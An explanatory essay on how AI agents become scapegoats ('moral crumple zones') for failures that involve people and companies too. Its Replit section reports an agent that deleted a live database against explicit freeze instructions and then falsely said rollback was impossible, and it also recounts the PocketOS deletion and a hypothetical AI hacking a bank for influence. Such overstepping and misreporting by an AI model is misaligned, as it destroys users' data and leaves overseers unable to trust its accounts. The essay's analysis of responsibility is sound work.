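# Blaming the AI agent as a moral crumple zone after failures

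## What a moral crumple zone is and how an AI agent can become one

A moral crumple zone is the part of a system that takes the blame for a failure it had little control over, and so shields the rest of the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term to describe people such as pilots, power-plant operators and the safety driver in a self-driving car. Organisations now also give work to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run commands, send messages or change records. When an agent deletes something it should have left alone, people often say that it "went rogue". That description can be partly fair, but it can also end the inquiry before anyone examines the role of the person who gave the agent its access, or of the company that sold it without a confirmation step.

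### Elish's concept and the crash of Flight 447

A car's crumple zone is the part of the body designed to fold in a collision and absorb force that would otherwise reach the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applied the idea to accidents in automated systems, arguing that responsibility may fall on a human who "had limited control over the behavior of an automated or autonomous system". Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the human, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. Elish allows that this can happen by accident.

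One of her two main cases is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that left Rio de Janeiro for Paris in 2009. On an A330, the pilot's stick sends signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. In the usual mode, Normal Law, the computer overrides any input that would stall the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air too steeply to hold it up. If a sensor fails, the system can switch to Alternate Law, which leaves the flying to the pilots and removes the stall protection.

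Over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed readings, so the aircraft reverted to Alternate Law and an alarm sounded. One of the junior pilots pulled the stick back, perhaps by instinct, and a stall warning followed. Pushing the nose down corrects a stall, and at that height there was time to do it, but the pilot kept pulling. The other pilot pushed forward, but the sticks give no physical feedback, so neither knew what the other was doing.

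Then the stall warning became misleading. The wings met the air at 41 degrees, where about 3 is normal, and the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

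Elish grants that the pilots used the stick wrongly and had enough information to recover. But they did not control the design of the sticks, the logic of the warning, or the pitot tubes. Airbus already knew that these tubes could ice up on the A330 and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems, which human factors research links to fading skills. The French investigators listed system feedback and training among the causes, alongside the crew's responses, but American news outlets led with the pilots.

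Elish traces part of this to certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. They don't certify the interaction between pilot and autopilot, which is where this flight went wrong. Officially, the autopilot had not malfunctioned, so the pilots were the only component that could have. This is why Elish says a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat, because the way people have built and certified the system directs the blame to one place before anyone looks for a culprit.

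Blame can shift from operators back to companies, but slowly. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the AF447 crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The court found that the companies should have dealt sooner with known risks, including pitot-tube icing and inadequate pilot training, according to Airways Magazine's *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*. The ruling goes further than Elish, who left the pilots some of the blame. It came seventeen years after the crash and reversed a 2023 acquittal, and Airbus planned to appeal, as Al Jazeera's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reported.

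Elish gives a similar account of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps because the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water and the indirect one misled them, but the press blamed human error. She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking did not operate while that software was driving. The safety driver had been negligent, but Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) note in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that only she was held criminally liable, after pleading guilty.

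### From human operators to machines

Elish used the term for human operators. In her cases, the technology looks faultless because a person takes the blame. Calling an AI agent a moral crumple zone extends her term and reverses the roles, since the technology takes the blame and people and organisations are protected. Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had already used the term this way in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, which reports an experiment on messaging apps. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, call blaming an AI agent the "mirror case" of what Elish described.

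The worry that people will blame the machine is older than Elish's term. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a computerized society: too many people have a hand in each system, developers dismiss bugs as inevitable, software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them, and people use the computer as a scapegoat. Once people have one explanation for an injury, they tend to underestimate the part that humans played. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, repeats her comparison of the computer to a bullet, which plays an active causal part in a shooting but has no intentions.

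Blaming an agent seems more reasonable than blaming a bullet, because an agent selects among possible actions, often in a job that a responsible person used to hold. Nissenbaum gave this replacement of people as a reason why blaming computers sounds plausible. People blame much simpler software too. When British students received exam results from an algorithm, people protested that "the algorithm got it wrong". An editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) replied that the algorithm had almost certainly done what people specified.

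### Cause, blame and liability

Suppose a small accounting firm uses an AI agent to delete duplicate files from its archive. The office manager, in a hurry, gives it an administrator's password. The agent deletes three years of a client's records, and the firm has no backup.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome, whether or not one deserves blame for it. Porter and colleagues use a broad test, under which a cause is any necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. By this test, the delete command, the password and the missing backup are all causes.

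Cooper and colleagues, following Nissenbaum and the philosopher Joel Feinberg, set a stricter condition for blame, which is that someone caused the harm through a faulty action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists the usual conditions as a causal link with some control over events, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. The office manager plausibly meets these conditions, but Porter and colleagues, like most philosophers, hold that the agent does not. Porter and colleagues reason that an AI system is not a voluntary actor because it cannot choose not to act as it does.

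Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty for a harm. The firm may owe the client money under its contract even if the office manager is usually careful and made a single mistake. The agent owes nothing, since no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. So the agent is first on the list of causes but isn't on either of the other lists. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. There is no such gap in the accounting firm's case, though the firm may be tempted to claim one.

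Its letter to the client could point at several parties besides the agent:

- The developer is the company that trained the underlying model.
- The product maker built the model into a tool and set the default safeguards, such as whether a deletion needs a human's approval.
- The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and grants its permissions. Permissions are what the agent's credentials technically allow it to do, whatever its instructions say. Here the instructions covered duplicates and the password covered everything.
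- The user gives the agent its task.

In the example, the firm is the deployer and the office manager is the user. A freelancer who runs an agent on a laptop is both, and a developer that sells its own tool is also the product maker. Cooper and colleagues describe how blame blurs along a chain of companies. A large company trains a general-purpose model, and smaller ones adapt it to particular jobs. If the large company never made clear what the model was fit for, it could be partly to blame when the model suits a job badly. They call tracing this blame an "addressable technical challenge", so the length of the chain is not a good reason to give up on it.

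### Four tests, applied to an agent

Elish gives no checklist, but her cases suggest four questions to ask about any component that is taking the blame.

1. Is it the component closest to the failure?
2. Did it have only limited control over what went wrong?
3. Does the blame it receives exceed the control it had?
4. Does this protect someone else?

The pilots of Flight 447 met all four conditions in the 2012 news coverage. An AI agent meets the first almost automatically, because it issued the command that did the damage. Meeting that condition draws attention to the agent but settles very little.

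It is harder to judge whether the agent's control was limited. The accounting firm's agent chose which files to delete, and another model might have stopped to ask. But it had no control over its password, its task or the state of the backups. Limited control is a matter of degree, as it was for the pilots, who did have their hands on the stick. If the agent had deleted files it was expressly instructed to keep, its own behaviour would be a larger part of the cause, and the label "moral crumple zone" would fit less well.

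Whether an AI agent is blamed for more than it controlled depends on how people explain the failure afterwards. Suppose the firm tells its client only that an AI assistant malfunctioned and deleted the records. The agent then takes all the blame for a failure that had at least three causes. If the firm also mentions the password and the missing backup, the agent is still criticized but is no longer a moral crumple zone.

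The short letter protects the office manager and the firm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the general prospect of companies evading blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". The letter does not protect the developer, however, because it calls the developer's model defective. Unlike a pilot, an agent is somebody's product, so blame may pass through it to the maker. Masley emphasizes this in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, arguing that when an application causes trouble, the public can identify the corporation behind it and press for a change, and programmers can alter the software, all of which is harder with a crowd of anonymous people.

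Elish's own counterexample lends Masley some support. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses. A newspaper headline blamed a "Computer Mistake", but by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Numerous lawsuits followed, and no moral crumple zone formed. But the Therac-25 had a defect that its manufacturer could fix, whereas pressure on a model's developer does not address a password that the deployer handed out. Masley's argument is therefore stronger for faults in the product than for faults in the permissions.

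### When the blamed component has nothing to lose

A pilot can lose a licence, a plant operator can resign, and a safety driver can plead guilty. Such punishments may be unjust, but somebody answers for the accident and colleagues take note. An AI agent cannot pay compensation or resign, and it will not be more careful because of what happened to another agent. A developer can retrain the model and a deployer can switch it off, but these are repairs that a person has to decide to make.

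*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) states that people who answer for an organisation's outcomes need both room for discretion and an aversion to punishment. A human in a moral crumple zone has only the aversion, while an AI agent comes close to the reverse, with some latitude in what it does and no stake in the consequences. Lasser-Chere and colleagues conclude that blaming an agent eliminates accountability instead of moving it. Their argument is conceptual, without data on how often this happens, and "eliminates" is too strong for cases like the Therac-25, where the injured sued the manufacturer. But blame may still end at the agent, because nothing about the agent itself directs it to anyone else.

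One objection to this is that Elish's cases are moral ones because a person suffers unfairly. If a machine cannot be wronged, then an AI agent cannot be a *moral* crumple zone. A firm that blames its software would merely be telling a half-truth, which can be described without a metaphor from car design.

The objection is right that blaming an agent does the agent no injustice, but the blame still harms other people. Lasser-Chere and colleagues take no position on machine consciousness, and the case against blaming agents doesn't need one. Elish's concept always had two parts, a component that absorbs blame and something else that this protects, and that protection does not depend on the component having feelings.

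Blaming the AI agent also harms the victims. Finding fault usually means identifying an actor, establishing that the actor had a duty, and connecting a breach of that duty to an injury. An article on AIhub says this procedure "was built for a world in which agents are human". A client who accepts that the AI did it has identified an actor with no duties and no money. To go further, the client must find out who issued the password, which only the firm knows. The victim may even end up being blamed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, uses the term *blame leakage* for blame that moves from an AI system to the victim or user when the system cannot legally bear it, and links the idea to Elish's moral crumple zone.

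The other harm is that blaming the agent leaves the causes of the failure in place. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe how owners and designers of early factory machinery blamed injuries on misuse by workers. Designers eventually adopted the principle, already stated in a 1915 text, that if safety depends on an operator's action, the machine should be built so that work cannot proceed without it. Those who were content to blame workers had no reason to make that change. Similarly, the accounting firm leaves the cause in place if it replaces its agent with a competitor's and gives the new one the same password.

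## How "the agent went rogue" tells the story, and how to rewrite it

A writer can put the blame on an AI agent without stating anything false, just by describing it like an employee who did something terrible on a bad day. The result is an intentional narrative, an account that explains an agent's action by motives, decisions or emotions.

In the sentence "The agent panicked and deleted the database," the agent is the grammatical subject, and no person or company appears. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* observes that an active verb casts its subject as someone who acts intentionally, even in a harmless sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". "Panicked" then adds a motive. Many readers will feel they now know why the database is gone, because people routinely explain each other's actions this way. If they ask anything more, they will probably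 ask about the agent, such as whether it is unstable.

But a motive explains only why the agent did it, not why it was able to. If a cashier steals from the safe out of greed, somebody still has to find out why the safe was open.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his community for software companies, with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. Replit made the product, and Anthropic developed the models the agent ran on, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*. On the ninth day Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the app's production database, which held live records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

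Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period during which nobody may change anything. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the freeze consisted only of typed instructions from Lemkin's side, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce them. Fortune described the freeze as a protective measure that the system was in, which makes it sound like a lock. The agent also had direct access to the live data, because Replit apps then used a single database for both testing and real customers. SaaStr half admits that it was at fault because nobody on its side had imagined that the two would share a database.

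*AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes the agent's reply when Lemkin pressed it for reasons: it had "panicked instead of thinking", supposedly because database queries came back empty. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. This was false, as The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks that covered database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data. SaaStr gives a mundane explanation for the false claim, which is that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

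Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July in a post that NDTV reproduced. He said Replit had begun to separate development databases, which are for testing, from production databases "to prevent this categorically". He also promised a refund, a postmortem and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

None of the changes on that list would make an agent less likely to panic, which would have been the obvious remedy if panic had been the main fault. Masad instead put the live data out of the agent's reach, which protects the data whether the agent panics, misreads a query or mistakes the live database for a test copy. According to Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, every app now has separate test and production databases, and the agent can read the production one only through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the test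 database still carry over to production when a user publishes the app, but the user has to approve them first. A mistake by the agent can therefore still cause data loss if the user approves it.

The remedy identifies a condition that Replit controlled and that would have prevented the loss, and readers could not guess that condition from the word "panicked". The remedy does not prove that the agent behaved well, because the agent ignored explicit instructions. A company may also simply fix first whatever it can fix over a weekend.

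### Decided, panicked, confessed, went rogue

A writer who says an agent *decided* to delete a database is claiming that it considered both the deletion and some alternative, and picked the deletion. Agents do select among possible actions, so this could be true. Good evidence would be planning text, written before the command, in which the agent identifies the database as live and considers asking the user first. Without such text, the agent may have picked the command while treating the database as a test copy, in which case it decided only to delete a test copy. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident summary with an AI-generated label, refers to the agent's "autonomous decision to delete" but also calls the deletion a mistake. Saying that the agent "decided" also leaves out who had decided, perhaps months before, that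 it could delete things without anyone's approval.

*Panicked* is a stronger claim, because panic is an emotional state that disrupts judgement. To support it, an investigator would need evidence of that state beyond the agent's own words, and some reason to think it changed what the agent did. Researchers may one day be able to provide both by measuring a model's internal activity. In the Replit case, the public has a sequence of events, in which queries came back empty and destructive commands followed. The word "panicked" draws attention away from why the results were empty and why a bad reaction to them could reach live data. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article asked about the access: "Why did the AI have access to production DBs in the first place?"

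A person who *confessed* knows what happened and admits it despite the consequences, which is largely why confessions persuade. An agent faces no such consequences. Lemkin also included the charge in his question, asking whether the agent had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". The agent agreed and repeated the charge at greater length. When Lemkin had it rate the damage, it gave itself 95 out of 100. Much the same applies to the "written confession" that PocketOS obtained from its agent in 2026. Some of what an agent "confesses" is useful, such as a list of the commands it ran, which an investigator can compare with the server's logs. Calling it a confession discourages that comparison, since people seldom check a confession as carefully as a denial.

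*Went rogue* implies that the agent escaped control. The phrase would fit an agent that got around a technical restriction or used a password nobody had given it. Lemkin used it for Replit's agent, which did disobey him but didn't bypass any restriction, because the product gave it access to the live database. "Disobeyed an instruction" is accurate here, while "went rogue" also suggests an escape that didn't happen. Before using the phrase, a writer should check what controls existed besides the instruction.

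### Why an agent's account of itself is weak evidence

After the deletion, the agent claimed that it had panicked and that nobody could restore the data. News reports treated the first claim as an admission and the second as a lie, but the same model produced both in the same conversation. People could check only the second claim, and it was wrong, which is a reason to trust the first less.

When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model generates its answer from the conversation so far, including any accusation in the question. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It warns that models may give coherent but misleading reasons, partly because of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user.

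*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested self-reports similar to "I panicked". Four models (Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1) had to submit data to a checker that rejected every attempt, for a new reason each time. With each action, the model had to name its current state and rate its distress from 1 to 7. The models also had a tool described as relieving "processing strain" and returning them to a neutral baseline, though it had no effect on the task.

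After the models used this tool, their distress ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" at 5 to "cautiously optimistic" at 3. A status-checking tool with a neutral description had a much smaller effect. Szeider also tested telling the models to ignore soothing language and report only on their progress, but this did not suppress the effect in two of the four models.

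The ratings changed with the wording even though the situation stayed the same. Szeider notes that the models might have been accurately reporting some internal state that the wording changed, but the ratings still didn't show how the task was going. Szeider also collected the ratings during the task, to limit after-the-fact reconstruction. Lemkin questioned the agent after the deletion, so its word "panicked" may reflect the tone of his questions as much as anything that happened before the command.

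Reasoning that an agent writes down before it acts is better evidence, but it can also mislead. *Project Ariadne* (2026) reports a test in which researchers forced an agent to start its reasoning from a false premise, a denial of human-caused climate change. Its final answer barely changed, so the written reasoning had not produced it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that a model in training learned a new behaviour long before it could describe it accurately.

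There is good evidence on the other side too. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that an honest explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked other models to predict the answers to slightly altered versions. The predictors tried once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

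gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) also supports this, finding that models trained on fixed explanations later described their own behaviour better than those explanations did.

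So it would be wrong to dismiss everything an agent writes about itself, but the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured are averages over thousands of short two-way choices, and an incident report concerns one event at the end of a long session. They also found that between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

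An agent's explanation is best used as a lead to test by rerunning the events. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. It proposes restoring the agent and its environment to the moment before the failure, changing only the suspected cause in what the agent sees, and letting it continue. For Replit, this would mean running the agent many times from just before the deletion, sometimes with empty query results in its history and sometimes with normal ones. If it deleted the database about equally often either way, the empty results were not the reason. If it did so only after empty results, it would be fair to say that it deleted the database because the queries came back empty, but saying that it panicked would still be a guess.

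Testing a cause by rerunning the agent from a saved state is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states that matched the originals exactly by their own check, but the continuations still differed from the original run in 9 states under one setting and 20 under another. The saved copies had left out the position of a random-number generator. Most people who write about an incident cannot run such a test, but they can still write that the agent deleted the data *after* the queries came back empty, and save *because* for claims that somebody has tested.

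They can also start from the logs. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied agents that write notes on their own failures before trying again. In 16 simulated household tasks where the notes had become repetitive, none of the 121 notes named the right object. One agent, whose task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, wrote 14 notes about a tomato and a microwave. When the researchers supplied failed actions from the log, 86% of the notes named the right object. The agents ran on an old model, GPT-3.5, and a newer one never mistook the object, so this error may be disappearing.

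### Recording who controlled what

A better account begins with a short record, made before anyone writes a sentence about why. It has four entries:

1. The action: what the agent did, from logs where possible.
2. The credential: what access made the action possible.
3. The instruction: what the user or deployer had told the agent to do or avoid.
4. The missing barrier: what would have stopped the action and was not there.

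The writer then adds to each entry the party who controlled it. For Replit, the public accounts support the following.

| Entry | What happened | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Commands that deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records | The agent issued them; Replit built the agent on Anthropic's models |
| Credential | Direct access to the production database during development | Replit |
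| Instruction | No changes without permission, with eleven warnings in capitals | Lemkin |
| Missing barrier | A separate production database, and a freeze that the platform could enforce | Replit |

Someone who controlled a decision is not necessarily at fault for it. Replit may have had an understandable reason for using one database, but readers can judge that only if the writer mentions it. Lemkin also made choices that the table omits. He put live records into an app he was still building, and he believed the agent about the rollback. He later told Fortune that he would have challenged it if he had known what he knew by then.

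Now take a headline, SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). The agent is the subject of all three verbs, and the company appears only as its owner. The last phrase is confused as well. A cover-up requires knowing the truth and hiding it, whereas a model that hallucinates produces a falsehood with no need for any such plan. With the record in hand, an editor could write:

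> AI Agent Deletes Customer's Live Database, Which Replit Had Left Open to It

This is about as long as the original. The agent still does the deleting, because it did, and Replit now has a verb of its own. The article might open like this:

> Replit's AI agent deleted about 2,400 records from SaaStr's live database, although its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. Replit had given the agent direct access to that database and had no way to enforce Lemkin's instruction. After the deletion, the agent incorrectly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work.

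If the agent's claim that it panicked seems worth reporting, one more sentence is enough: "When Lemkin asked why, the agent replied that it had panicked." This sentence reports what the agent wrote and what prompted it, without presenting the panic as fact.

Replacing "panicked" with "data was deleted during a code freeze" makes the account worse, because the passive removes the agent and still doesn't mention Replit. An active verb can also hide who acted if its subject is abstract, as in "a misconfiguration led to data loss". Masad's own post was more candid than either, since he wrote that the "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database". But he then wrote that this "should never be possible" without adding that Replit's design had made it possible. Making the nearest person the subject doesn't help much either. The Stack's headline has the "vibe coding CEO"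 delete the database, which leaves out Replit just as "AI agent panics" does.

Some entries in the rewritten account will stay blank. For example, The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell what the agent was working on when it ran the commands. The account should say that this is unknown and name who could supply the information, here Lemkin and Replit, instead of attributing a motive to the agent.

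### A vocabulary audit and its limits

In September 2026, Lasser-Chere and colleagues went further, wanting to replace the vocabulary altogether. They argue that words such as "learning", "values" and "decision" come from the study of humans and carry assumptions about continuous selves with inner lives. They also accuse organisations of "institutional responsibility laundering", in which such words shift responsibility from the people who configure a system to the system itself.

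Their audit consists of six questions to ask of any document about an agent, incident reports included. Does it:

- describe the agent as learning from experience or building a track record?
- explain the agent's behaviour by its intent, concern or values?
- treat greater capability as a sign of greater trustworthiness?
- assume that the agent will hesitate or push back when it should?
- extend the agent's authority because it has behaved consistently so far?
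- hold the agent accountable, or fail to name a human who is?

If the answer to any question is "yes", they recommend different wording. They list 37 terms, 23 in current use and 14 replacements. For example, they replace "decision" with "output selection" and call an agent's explanation of itself a "post-hoc mirage".

The fourth question would have been useful at SaaStr. Eleven warnings in capitals make sense only if you assume the agent will hold back when told often enough, and Lasser-Chere and colleagues advise relying on limited authorisation instead. The last of the six questions is the best because the answer has to be a name.

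The replacement terms are less convincing. "The agent's output selection removed the database" is no clearer about who gave the agent access than "the agent decided to delete the database". The paper's opening example has the same weakness. In 2023 Microsoft explained the strange behaviour of its chatbot Bing Chat by saying that long conversations could leave the model "confused". The paper's preferred wording, "output distributions deviating from expected statistical profiles under extended context windows", is more technical and doesn't mention anyone at Microsoft. "Mirage" is also too strong a word for explanations that, on the evidence of Mayne and colleagues, do carry some information.

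Lasser-Chere and colleagues describe their analysis as conceptual. They concede that one of Microsoft's responses, a limit on the length of conversations, was defensible under either description, and that they cannot show that different words would have led the company to different engineering decisions. The Replit case counts against any stronger claim, because Replit started separating its databases within days even though everyone involved was using the word "panicked". SaaStr's account mentions both "panicked" and the shared database in the same paragraph. Psychological wording evidently does not stop engineers from finding the fault, at least when they own the product and the customer is complaining in public. Readers with no other source of information are in a weaker position, and how wording affects their judgements is a question for experiments.

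### When an intentional verb is worth keeping

Intentional verbs also have a respectable defence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it is often most practical to treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals, a strategy he called the intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recounts his example of a chess program. Someone who assumes the program "wants" to protect its queen can predict its next move far more easily than someone who works through its code. The strategy requires no view on whether the program really wants anything.

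Verbs like "tried" and "chose" are also useful for describing agents. If a report says "The agent was trying to finish the task and used whatever access it had", a deployer can act on it by removing access that the task doesn't need. A description in terms of probable outputs would be longer and wouldn't help anyone during an incident. Banning every such verb would also produce prose that few people would read, and writers would soon drift back to passives such as "data was deleted".

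Dennett's defence, however, supports some of the four verbs better than others. "Tried to finish the task" is useful because it helps readers predict what the agent will do in new circumstances. "Decided" can also help, if the writer specifies what the agent was choosing between. "Panicked" helps very little unless someone can state what triggers the panic, and then the prediction comes entirely from the trigger. "Went rogue" doesn't help at all, since it amounts to "did something we did not expect". Even a verb that lets readers predict the agent's behaviour perfectly leaves out who gave the agent its access, so the writer has to add that in the next clause.

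## What experiments show about who gets blamed

Describing an AI agent as acting intentionally protects people only if readers blame the agent and therefore blame those people less. Experiments give good evidence that people blame AI systems, but weaker evidence that this reduces the blame on anyone else. When it does, the reduction is usually larger for the person who used the AI than for the company that built it.

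### The bank-hacking experiments

The most detailed evidence comes from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), which reports five online experiments with British and American participants. All five use the same fictional crime, in which a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars. A user, Henry Brown, had asked the system to "generate money quickly" without mentioning banks or crime. The AI weighed several options and chose on its own to hack the bank.

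Participants rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the loss, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen it. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without Brown, and how likely without the AI. A low estimate means the participant saw that party as essential to the loss. Each rating had its own scale, so a participant could give both Brown and the AI 100 for blame.

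In Study 1, the 50 participants blamed the AI more than Brown, with average ratings of 78.4 and 45. They also rated the AI higher on causality (80.4 against 42.2) and foreseeability (67.9 against 38.1). They thought the loss would have been very unlikely without the AI (16.1) and somewhat unlikely without Brown (38.3).

When participants explained their ratings, they wrote about intent and foresight (26% of responses), the AI's autonomy (20%) or its breaking a norm (18%) more often than about the AI being closest to the damage, as the pilots of Flight 447 were.

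Study 2 varied how much the AI chose for itself, with 52 to 56 people reading each of three versions. When the AI chose the method, as in Study 1, its blame averaged 73.7 and Brown's 49.7. When Brown explicitly told the AI to break into the bank's accounts, the order reversed, with Brown's blame averaging 86.7 and the AI's 47.4. In the third version, the AI chose the goal too. Brown had only mentioned wanting money for a political campaign, and the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence and hacked the bank to get some.

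That last story is close to what people usually mean by an AI going rogue. The AI's blame was 73.2, practically the same as when it had picked a terrible way to carry out a request. Brown's blame hardly changed either, at 49.4, although he had only talked about his plans. The AI's choice to hack reduced Brown's blame, and adding a sinister ambition made no measurable difference.

In Study 3, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank and he did it, he got 87.1 for blame, about as much as he had got for giving the order himself. When the AI told him only to "generate money quickly" and he decided to hack the bank, his blame rose to 93.9, compared with 73.7 for an AI that had made the same decision. The AI got 25.9 for giving the vague instruction, compared with 49.7 for a human who had given the same one. So people blame a human more than an AI for the same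 bad choice, though they do blame the AI.

Carro and Lagnado suspect that perceived autonomy explains this. A person who receives a criminal order can refuse it, so obeying looks like a choice. Participants may have thought the AI was more tightly bound by its user's instructions.

The table gives the average blame in every version, including the versions in Studies 4 and 5, which add a developer and then split the AI into parts.

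| Study and version | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI chooses to hack | 45.0 | 78.4 | not included |
| 2: Brown orders the hack | 86.7 | 47.4 | not included |
| 2: AI chooses to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 | not included |
| 2: AI also sets the goal | 49.4 | 73.2 | not included |
| 3: AI orders the hack, Brown does it | 87.1 | 57.3 | not included |
| 3: AI asks for money, Brown chooses to hack | 93.9 | 25.9 | not included |
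| 4: Brown orders the hack, developer ignored a test result | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| 4: AI chooses to hack, developer tested too little | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| 5: Brown orders the hack, AI in two parts | 92.9 | model 48.1, tool 49.7 | not included |
| 5: AI chooses to hack, AI in two parts | 28.2 | model 69.9, tool 79.3 | not included |

### Naming the developer relieves the user

Study 4 is the most relevant to moral crumple zones because it includes the company that made the AI. In the version where the AI chose to hack, investigators found that the developer had done too little security testing and could have anticipated the failure with more. They also found that Brown had left the AI running while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to monitor it.

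Participants blamed the developer most (82.2), then the AI (68.5) and Brown (36.4). Although the AI had done the hacking, they rated the developer as at least as much of a cause (81.8 against 73.3, a difference that just missed statistical significance). These figures come from the paper's appendix because the main text has some errors. One of its tables gives Brown's foreseeability as 28.05 where the appendix gives 25.08, and the results paragraph for Study 4 repeats the one for Study 5.

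Brown, rather than the developer, came off lightly, which suggests that the AI was not absorbing blame on its maker's behalf. Compared with the same story without a developer in Study 2, Brown's blame rating fell from 49.7 to 36.4 and his causality rating from 50.9 to 38.1, even though the new version added a careless act by him. The AI's ratings did not change significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human party to the story changes how people judge the other humans in it, but not how they judge the AI.

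People's estimates of what would have happened without Brown suggest a reason. In Study 2, they put the chance of the loss without him at 41 out of 100, and at 57 once they knew about the developer. They may have reasoned that if a company releases a poorly tested system to millions of people, somebody's careless request will eventually trigger a failure.

The developer's wrongdoing reduced blame only for a user who had meant no harm, which describes most people whose agents delete something. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had discovered in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. Brown's blame was still 87.5, about the same as without the developer.

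Carro and Lagnado present these results as evidence against a responsibility gap, since people readily held a human party responsible for what an autonomous AI did. That fairly describes how people react. But the developer was at fault in both versions, and participants learned that an investigation had found this. No version had a developer that had tested its system properly. Nor did anyone in Study 1 rate a developer, so we can't tell from the results whether readers think of the company when nobody mentions it. Study 4 does show that people will blame a company heavily once someone tells them what it did wrong.

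It also suggests that people who write these accounts may reduce the blame on one party by mentioning another's failings. For example, if the accounting firm tells its client that the model's developer skipped some safety tests, the client may judge the office manager more kindly, even though the manager still handed over the same administrator's password.

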